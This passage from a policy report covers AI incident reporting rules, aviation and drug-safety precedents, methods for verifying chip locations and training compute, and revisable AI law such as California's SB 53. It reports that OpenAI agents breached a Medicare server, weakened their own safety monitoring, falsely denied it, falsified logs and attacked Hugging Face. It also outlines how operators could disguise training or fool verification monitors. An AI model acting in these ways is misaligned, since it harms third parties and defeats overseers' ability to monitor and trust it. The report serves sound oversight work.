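The Commission's powers have limits. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall order can remove a hosted model from the European market, but it can't retrieve downloaded weights. The Commission also acts more slowly than a developer using its own controls, since officials have to gather evidence and hear the company's side. The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic had not formally begun by early December.

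Staffing limits how many reports the AI Office can follow up. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people, nearly three times its size when enforcement began.

### What the reports so far can tell anyone

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of many of them months later. The models of those months may have behaved unusually badly, but the cluster could equally reflect which logs OpenAI reviewed first.

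Nineteen cases can't be turned into a rate of misbehaviour. The review that found the Medicare breach covered billions of runs, and in most of them an agent probably had no opportunity to harm anyone outside the company. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cases the review missed or how many the company decided not to publish. A rival that has published no cases may have safer agents, or it may not have checked them for misbehaviour.

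The disclosures are still valuable because they describe behaviour that other developers can test for. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports two further cases, which OpenAI described on 20 October, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. This case comes closer to the American definition than the Medicare breach does, because the agent deceived its developer about monitoring. To meet the definition, the deception would still have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI said the behaviour might be benign over-persistence. Lawyers could easily disagree in good faith about whether California was entitled to a report.

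Official figures are not yet available to compare with OpenAI's. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual report on critical safety incidents. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois' by January 2029. All three states exempt the individual incident reports from public records laws, and their annual reports will contain only anonymised, combined information. Because there are roughly five frontier developers in the world, officials may have to remove nearly all the detail to stop readers guessing which company was involved.

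A low number of reported incidents in California could mean that models caused little harm, that the definition of an incident excluded most of the harm, or that developers missed it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement California's law, concludes that the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats how to sort those reports as a design choice that California has not yet made.

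Losses at each step multiply. Suppose that developers notice half of all serious events, classify half of those as reportable, and report 90 per cent of the events they classify that way. The share that reaches an authority is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.23.

Even if heavy fines raised the last figure to 100 per cent, the total would rise only to 25 per cent. Better detection, or a definition that covered more events, would raise it much more.

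### What aviation and drug safety suggest

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's pilots.

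The Federal Aviation Administration set up a voluntary reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details, issues alerts and publishes accounts that other crews can learn from. It has received more than two million reports.

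Pilots have a practical reason to use it. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, though it may still record the violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A separate system requires operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent investigator, immediately after a serious accident. The board publishes its findings, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

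AI law has the beginnings of the compulsory reporting system but little of the protected one. The EU code of practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is far weaker than a promise not to punish, and act legal doubts whether the statement will hold in practice. The code also calls for information about near misses only when they form a pattern connected to a serious incident. The United crew's mistake would not have qualified on its own. The closest AI equivalent may be the Medicare breach, an intrusion that reached a health agency's server but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patient's records.

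Copying aviation's protection for people who report incidents would take care. NASA's system protects individual pilots, who also risk their own lives when something goes wrong. An AI company that escaped penalties by filing a report could file mainly to protect itself. It would be safer to protect engineers who report near misses and leave the company fully liable for serious harm. Anonymity in NASA's system also depends on the large number of pilots. If only three people work on a monitoring system, their employer will quickly work out who wrote a report about it.

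Drug safety shows the risk of relying on reports alone. In the United States, manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning about them, while doctors mostly report voluntarily. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies, mostly of voluntary reporting, and found that a median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some studies, but not in most hospital studies.

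Requiring drug companies to report doesn't solve this by itself, because they can pass on only what they hear from doctors and patients. The developer of a hosted model can examine the conversation or the agent's actions directly, within the limits of its privacy promises, whereas a drug company can't watch a patient take a tablet. So it makes more sense to require AI developers to search their own records than to require this of drug companies.

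Even good reporting can miss an increase in a common problem. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a clinical trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common in elderly people, so a doctor whose elderly patient had one had no particular reason to suspect the drug. If a companion app made its users slightly lonelier, few of them would file an incident report, and a regulator would need a controlled study to find the effect.

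## Verifying how chips are used and what was trained

Incident reports and embedded assessors both depend on the developer disclosing everything it runs. If the developer of the hypothetical model Juniper trained a larger model on undisclosed chips, METR could work in its offices for months without hearing of it. To rule this out, someone has to check the hardware. The chips and electricity a large training run needs are much harder to hide than code.

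A verifier has to establish where the chips are, what they are doing, and whether the developer's declared training run produced the model. An inspector could count every chip in a building without learning what any of them computed, or confirm every detail of Juniper's training while a second run went on elsewhere. Lifland (2026) similarly argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors must show both that the computing they can see matches the company's claims and that the company has no computing they can't see.

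The verifier may be a regulator with legal power over a company, or a foreign government checking that another state is complying with a treaty. Treaties are harder to verify because a state can use its intelligence services to deceive the inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes such an opponent. Research on smuggling usually assumes a weaker one, which partly explains why its conclusions are more optimistic.

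### Locating the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Because advanced AI chips come from so few factories, inspectors could record each new chip before it leaves the supply chain.

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. Manufacturers supply the numbers and owners report every sale or move, so the registry shows where each chip ought to be. Its main weakness is that a registry started today could track new chips well but might never find some of those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the others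 to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Officials can test a registry by asking for chips back. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would pick serial numbers at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship each chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If 5 per cent of a company's chips had gone missing, the chance that a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them is

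1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

The extra work would be small for owners, since a study of one supercomputing centre found that about nine in every 2,000 chips already need replacing each year. It would be greater for the embassies, which would need secure storage and staff trained to identify chips.

Delay-based checks can verify a chip's location without anyone moving the chip. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip that should be in Singapore answers a Singapore server within 2 milliseconds, it is probably no more than 200 kilometres away. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this method as harder to fake than satellite positioning or an internet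 address.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have tested a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

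The check works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it can't be used on chips in transit or in a warehouse. It also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key or takes control of the servers. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that using the check for a treaty would probably require better protection against tampering.

### Inspecting the site

Site inspection is the oldest of these methods, and it works now. The company sends its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and its shipping records. Inspectors then visit the building, check a random sample of chips against the list, photograph what they find and file a report, which gives a count of the chips in that building on that day only.

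Inspectors need to check more than labels. Prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had deceived inspectors about equipment already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the machines work, and suggest turning on a chip and having it prove its identity with its secret key. They rate inspection as highly effective but too costly for routine use, and would reserve it for risky exports. Live video costs less but is easier to fake.

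The larger problem for training rules is how quickly a run can finish. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Its total speed is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second.

At that speed the data centre passes California's threshold of 10^26 operations after

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

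A cluster that can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days passes the European threshold of 10^25 in about 3 days. If inspectors come every 91 days, the operator could complete three runs of 10^26 operations between visits, or about 30 runs of 10^25. A single surprise visit on a random day of the quarter would have about a 32 per cent chance of falling within one 29-day run, and a 3 per cent chance of falling within a 3-day run. Inspectors who only count chips wouldn't recognise a training run even if they arrived during one.

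Quarterly inspections can confirm a chip inventory, but enforcing a limit on training requires either continuous measurement or records that let an inspector later reconstruct what the chips did. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that even a delay of several days could be too long if AI were rapidly improving itself.

### Measuring power and network traffic

An electricity meter gives a rough, continuous measure of chip use across a whole site. The verifier compares the power the site draws with what the declared chips should need for the declared work. If the operator reports that half its chips are idle but the site draws nearly as much power as at full load, the report is probably wrong. Meters are available now, but a site's total power use doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, since both can use a lot of power.

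Network traffic is more informative because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging their results. Juniper has 500 billion parameters. At two bytes each, one full exchange of updates is 10^12 bytes. Over a link that carries one gigabit per second, it would take

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours,

and training requires many thousands of such exchanges. A written answer to a customer is a few thousand bytes and takes far less than a second.

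Scher and Thiergart propose a physical limit based on this difference. Inspectors would divide the chips into small groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors wouldn't have to see the company's code, but they would need access to the building to install and monitor the limit. The main technical weakness is that researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that works this year may be too loose in a few years.

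### Distinguishing training from ordinary use

Workload classification uses measurements from a chip to identify the kind of work it is doing. Training differs from inference (using a model to answer questions) because only training updates the model's parameters. The speed of each update depends mainly on how fast the chip can read and write its memory, so the chip's power use follows a distinctive pattern during updates.

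Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. They also tried four ways of disguising training. A classifier prepared for other kinds of disguise caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of them. It caught 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule to detect the weight update. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so even a detector that sometimes fails can slow down developers who try to evade it.

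*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that needed no examples of prohibited work. It learned only what a chip's current looks like when the chip is idle or doing declared inference, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recordings of AI training and caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

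That is excellent for one chip, but 100,000 chips with the same rate of false alarms would produce

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour.

The estimate is rough because it relies on a single alarm. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at once, so a verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips trigger alarms at the same time. This approach still needs to be tested in a full data centre.

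The monitor's other weakness is the recording it learns from. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording "permitted" work, the monitor can learn to accept training and later miss it without any sign of trouble. The verifier therefore has to supervise that first recording closely.

Both methods require an outsider's probe on the hardware. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) instead uses readings that chips already report, such as power and temperature, which makes its method much cheaper. The method works well when the operator is honest, and according to Gargiulo and Kulp its average accuracy against twenty kinds of disguise was 98.2 per cent. But the operator's own software reports the readings, so a better classifier won't help if the operator falsifies them.

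The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference, and the software then updates the model based on the results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart, and that researchers have no full plan for governing the computing power used for inference.

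### Security features on the chip

Chips could collect some of this evidence themselves. One design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. This processor takes snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compares them with the work the operator has declared, and can control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. A protective enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The verifier would receive confirmation that the chip had followed the rules, without seeing the model or its data.

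Another proposal would require cryptographic keys from several parties before a frontier training run could begin. Two governments could each hold a key, so that neither could start a large run alone.

None of this is ready. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the wider framework as being at an early design stage. A feature that manufacturers can only build into new chips would not cover the roughly 20 million chips that already exist. Each government would also have to trust that the other hadn't found a way to defeat the enclosure.

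### Rerunning parts of a declared training run

A verifier can repeat small parts of the training run that Juniper's developer declared to check that it produced Juniper. Locating and watching the chips doesn't establish this. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code, the settings and the order of the data, and gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy so that a later swap would be detected. The verifier picks intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each one, and compares the result with the next copy. The two need to match closely but not exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

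Suppose Juniper's run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 5 per cent of them. Repeating 60 random intervals would expose the fraud with a probability of

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

That takes 0.6 per cent of Juniper's 6 × 10^25 operations, or about ten days on 1,000 chips. Sampling is much worse at finding a small deception. If the developer had falsified a single interval, the same 60 checks would miss it more than 99 times in 100.

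The verifier must handle the developer's weights, data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing the verification in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". A domestic regulator with a duty of confidentiality could probably begin sooner than two rival states.

A perfect match doesn't rule out a second, hidden run. To rule one out, the verifier adds up all the computation the chips could have done and subtracts the work it has confirmed. In 91 days, the data centre with 100,000 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. To show that the remainder is too small for a hidden run of 10^26 operations, the verifier must account for about 68 per cent of the total, rising to about 97 per cent for a hidden run of 10^25.

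Much of that total will be inference for customers, so verifying inference matters too. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The company commits to a particular model, and the software then produces a cryptographic proof that this model gave a certain answer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times the original computing. Proving every answer would take far too much computing, but proving one in 1,000 would add only roughly 7 to 10 per cent.

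Checks on inference could support a complete halt to training, because any computing that isn't confirmed inference would be suspect. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against putting most of the effort into this approach. Verifying that training stays under a limit is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue, and governments might find a limit easier to accept than a halt.

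### What is ready

| Mechanism | What the verifier learns | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and return requests | Where chips should be, and whether sampled chips are there | Older chips without a known owner | About a year |
| Delay-based location checks | The rough location of a connected chip | No information during shipping or storage | Prototype; about a year for export controls, longer for treaties |
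| Site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | A run can finish between visits | Now |
| Site power measurement | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Cannot tell training from inference | Now |
| Limits on network speed | Whether groups of chips can train together | Methods that need less communication | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Workload classification | Whether a chip is training | Little testing beyond single chips | Laboratory results |
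| On-chip security features | Whether the chip followed set rules | Tampering, and chips that lack the features | Years |
| Rerunning training samples | Whether the declared run produced the model | Exposure of company secrets | Possible within one country; years for rival states |
| Proof of inference | Which model gave an answer | Very high computing cost | Prototype |

The estimates of about a year come from Avellar and Grunewald and assume the framework of American export controls. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, but that physical inspection could begin immediately. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that simpler measures, such as rerunning samples of a model's output, might take around a year to implement. It also guesses that developers would need at least another year to find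 training methods that get around these measures, unless AI sped up that research.

A government that wanted certainty today could shut a data centre down and check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the reliable last resort. Better verification methods would mainly allow permitted work to continue, so companies have a strong reason to help develop them.

### Auditing how a company divides its computing

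Regulators may want to know how much of a company's computing goes into making AI more capable, even if no single run crosses a threshold. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a regular audit of this, which they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the person or account responsible and, depending on the kind of work, the model, code or data involved.
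2. It converts the different chips to a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to classify each job. Work that improves both capability and safety counts as capabilities research.
3. It publishes the totals, for example every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as something else.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

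In an example disclosure with hypothetical figures, 64 per cent of the computing goes to capabilities research and 19 per cent to serving customers. Filters that detect misuse and research that doesn't improve capabilities take 4 per cent each, and 7 per cent is idle. The remaining 2 per cent appears to be customer use that feeds back into training.

Fortnightly disclosure suits the speed of training much better than a quarterly visit, though 100,000 chips can still perform about 4.8 × 10^25 operations in two weeks. A regulator needs totals as well as percentages, because a company that doubles its chips and keeps capabilities research at 64 per cent has doubled the computing behind that research.

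The classification requires judgement, because an engineer who improves how Juniper checks its own work may be making it safer, more capable or both. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, and they count mixed work as capabilities research to limit abuse. The auditor also lacks transcripts for some of the inference because of the no-records contracts discussed earlier.

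AI agents can falsify the logs, as some of OpenAI's did in July, so the auditor needs outside evidence to check them. It could compare the logged chip-hours with electricity meter readings and cloud companies' bills. It would also need a reliable inventory of the company's chips, because the logs can't reveal machines that were never logged.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to misreport. They estimate that additional measures, which they call robust auditing, could together limit the error in a disclosure to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. Nobody has yet measured the error in a working audit. In the introduction to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

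Whether an error of 6 per cent is acceptable depends on the rule being checked. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, the true share of capabilities research in the example could be between 58 and 70 per cent, which is accurate enough to show the company's priorities. It would be much less useful for checking a promise to keep the share below 15 per cent, since a reported share of 15 per cent could really be 21. For the data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 6 per cent over a quarter is about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, which could hide a training run at the European threshold but not one at California's.

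### Smaller and more scattered training

A verifier can monitor only the chips it knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how easily outsiders could find an undeclared data centre. The table combines their findings with the training speeds calculated above.

| Chips, each equal to an H100 | Approximate power | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | What an observer could see |
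|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 9½ months | Large cooling equipment, unusual for the size of the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9½ months | 8 years | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 79 years | A 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment |

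Satellite images work well for finding data centres down to about 10 MW. In the one analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Electricity records become less useful below about the same size, because many ordinary businesses use as much power as a small data centre. Intelligence agencies may do better than this public research suggests. But the table assumes nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 chips.

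For now, the limits of detection roughly match the existing thresholds, since a site just small enough to escape notice would need about a month to reach 10^25 operations. Better training methods would end this match, and their rate of improvement would affect only when that happens. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A site with 1,000 chips, which would look much like a hospital from outside, could then reach that capability in 80 days.

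Distributed training has a similar effect because it lets several small sites do the work of a large one. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart think treaty verifiers might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Splitting a run among commercial cloud companies is easier to catch, because those companies know their customers and can see what each one rents. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist think this kind of splitting can probably be detected. Their method doesn't help when the same organisation owns all the sites and has declared none of them.

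Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will become unmanageable before tracking new ones or monitoring declared ones does. Governments can reduce the problem by starting a registry early, because each year without one adds chips that someone will later have to find. If every new chip goes straight into a monitored site, the hidden stock stops growing and the chips already in it gradually become obsolete.

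### What companies and governments would allow

The most informative checks tend to be the most intrusive. A delay-based check only needs to reveal a chip's general location, so it is probably the easiest to accept. A power probe requires access to the machines and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, probably continuous on-site monitoring. It could also be used for spying, because other researchers have recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from similar signals. An agreement could limit how often the probe takes a reading. The classifier worked almost as well after Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate to 1/256 of the original, though even these less frequent readings might still reveal sensitive information.

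Domestic law can require companies to accept inspections, but a sovereign state can refuse inspections by another country. The United States can make checks a condition of sale for chips that American companies sell abroad, which gives it some leverage. It has no such leverage over chips that China designs and makes for itself. Any agreement covering those chips would probably have to give Chinese inspectors comparable access to American data centres, including ones that hold military or commercial secrets.

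Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Two governments could begin verification soon if they let inspectors live beside each other's data centres, but must wait for secure chips if they keep inspectors out. The choice is therefore largely political, though research so far has concentrated on the engineering.

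Nuclear verification shows that states sometimes accept a good deal of intrusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident containers. United Nations inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to check that nobody was using missile-engine test stands for prohibited work. But Iraq had accepted those inspectors after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, so its case is weak evidence of what an undefeated power would allow. AI chips are also harder to regulate than weapons material in one respect, because the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant.

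Iraq also showed the danger of inspecting only declared sites. The IAEA's early safeguards concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to combine inspections with much broader information about each country. Avellar and Grunewald draw the same lesson for chips. For AI, that information could include sales records, building permits, interviews and whistleblower reports, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be effective against many kinds of violation. These sources also become weaker as sites shrink, because a small data centre employs fewer people who could report it.

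## Writing laws that can be revised as evidence arrives

Better training methods will gradually make today's compute thresholds too high and today's limits on network speed too loose. A law that fixes such details permanently will stop working within a few years. Legislators can instead include a procedure for revising the details.

### The revision loop

A law that can be revised as evidence arrives sets a goal, requires someone to produce evidence, names who must read it, and gives someone the power to change the details by a fixed date. Suppose a law aims to stop general-purpose models from helping amateurs attack computer networks. Every quarter, the developer of a hypothetical model called Juniper sends the model's hacking test results to an agency, whose analysts read them. By 1 March each year, the agency's director must either change the testing rules or publish reasons for keeping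 them.

The reports may go unread if no one is assigned to read them, and a reader who can't change the rules can only recommend changes. A set date matters because officials usually have something more urgent to do.

The law also has to specify what happens if nobody decides by the deadline. The old rule can stay in force, lapse or tighten automatically. Anyone who prefers the default outcome has a reason to stall, so the choice of default can matter more than the deadline.

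### Six instruments

The table gives one real case for each instrument. Most come from outside AI because AI law is too new to have been revised many times.

| Instrument | Case | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Two synthetic stimulants, 3-MMC and 3-CMC | 15 months from the risk assessment in November 2021 to the deadline for national bans | Both joined the EU's list of illegal drugs |
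| Code of practice: commitments that companies help write and choose to sign | The EU's code on disinformation | 13 months from the Commission's guidance in May 2021 to the new code | 44 commitments replaced 21 |
| Technical standard | ISO/IEC 27001, on information security | 9 years between editions, then 3 years for companies to switch | 11 new controls, including one for cloud services |
| Regulatory sandbox | Utah's AI policy office and mental-health chatbots | 10 months from the office's opening in July 2024 to a new law | Limits on selling users' data, and a duty to disclose that the chatbot is not human |
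| Sunset clause: an expiry date that forces legislators to renew a law or lose it | Section 215 of the US Patriot Act | 2 years from the Snowden leaks of June 2013 | An end to the bulk collection of Americans' phone records |
| Planned adaptation: reviews and research scheduled from the start | The US limit on fine particles in air | Reviews due every 5 years, but changes to the annual limit after 15 and then 11 | The annual limit fell from 15 to 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre |

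The drugs case resembles AI regulation because chemists can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result legally. The European Commission adopted the ban only four months after the scientists' assessment. Scrutiny, publication and changes to national law took most of the other eleven months.

EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of a statute. This keeps elected legislators in control and limits how far unelected officials can rewrite the law, a common objection to delegated acts. The Commission can therefore lower the AI Act's compute threshold, but it could not have used a delegated act to add the chapter on general-purpose models that its 2021 proposal lacked. Responding to the biggest surprises still requires the full legislative procedure. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's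 reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress would have to spell out any power to revise an AI law.

Codes of practice can develop quickly because companies supply much of the expertise, but this also gives companies influence over the text, especially if they can refuse to sign. Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023, less than a year after it was revised. Meta declined to sign the AI Act's code for general-purpose models in 2025. A company outside a code still has to obey the underlying law, so codes work better as a way to comply with a legal duty than as a replacement for one.

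Slow revision of the information security standard gave companies plenty of time to plan, since a firm could keep a certificate under the 2013 edition until October 2025. Twelve years would be far too long for frontier AI, but developers could reasonably complain if their duties changed without warning, because a training run can take months and cost a great deal. Legislators can reduce this problem by fixing the revision procedure and a minimum notice period in advance, with an exception for emergencies. Companies would then know when the rules might change, even if they couldn't predict how.

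Utah combined its trial with lawmaking. Its AI office agreed to relaxed terms with ElizaChat, a company building a mental-health chatbot for teenagers, and also consulted clinicians and other companies. The agreement was only a few months old when the new law passed, so legislators probably learned more from the consultation than from the trial. Sandboxes are also voluntary, so the companies most likely to cause harm may not apply.

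A sunset clause forces legislators to vote on whether to renew a law but doesn't give them the facts they need to judge it. Congress had already renewed section 215 of the Patriot Act several times, with little change, before Edward Snowden revealed how intelligence agencies were using it. An AI law that expired every three years would have the same weakness if companies redacted the evidence legislators needed. The law could also lapse, as section 215 did in March 2020 when Congress failed to agree on another renewal.

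The American air quality law has more of the loop than any other case in the table. It sets a health goal and a review date, and an independent scientific committee advises the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency has still missed its five-year deadlines, and its decisions have changed with the president. It kept the limit at 12 in 2020, lowered it to 9 in 2024, and asked a court to cancel the lower limit in November 2025. Officials can use a power of revision to weaken a rule as easily as to strengthen it. They were slowed in this case because the agency had published its scientific reasons for the limit and could not simply remove it.

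### California's SB 53

California has come closest in the United States to building a process for revising frontier AI rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a concern that such rules could miss smaller, more efficiently trained models with dangerous capabilities. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows that approach and took effect in January 2026.

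The "trust" part lets large developers write their own safety rules. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists ten subjects that a company's published framework must cover. They include how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

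The "verify" part is less substantial. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and employees who report dangers have some legal protection. Large developers also send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They may redact trade secrets from published documents but must describe the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

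Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments and that the law sets no minimum for what they must commit to. A company could publish a framework stating that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It would get bad publicity but would apparently still comply with the law. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of the framework.

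The usual defence of SB 53 is that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write good detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues, in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, see the law as a response to the evidence dilemma, because it produces information that later laws can use. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* welcomes the room for experiment that the law's narrow scope leaves. The defence is persuasive only if the law produces the information and someone uses it.

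#### How the definitions change

Each year, California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These criteria address the problems of legal certainty and hidden compute.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general amend the definitions, but the final bill left this to the legislature. This kept control with elected representatives but made updates slower. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this approach workable in California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but not in Congress, where an update can take years even when most members agree it is needed.

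The review also leaves out the definition of a "critical safety incident", which determines what companies must report and was the first definition to fail.

### SB 53's first year

Before the law took effect, only three of 13 AI companies in a Stanford University study regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). California's emergency services office then opened a portal where developers confidentially file incident reports and summaries of internal risk, as described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The public will not see even a combined account of the incidents until 2027. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* also gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first review of the law's definitions.

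The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the most serious known incident of the year, but California state officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The attack nevertheless prompted a revision outside the statute's own procedure. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

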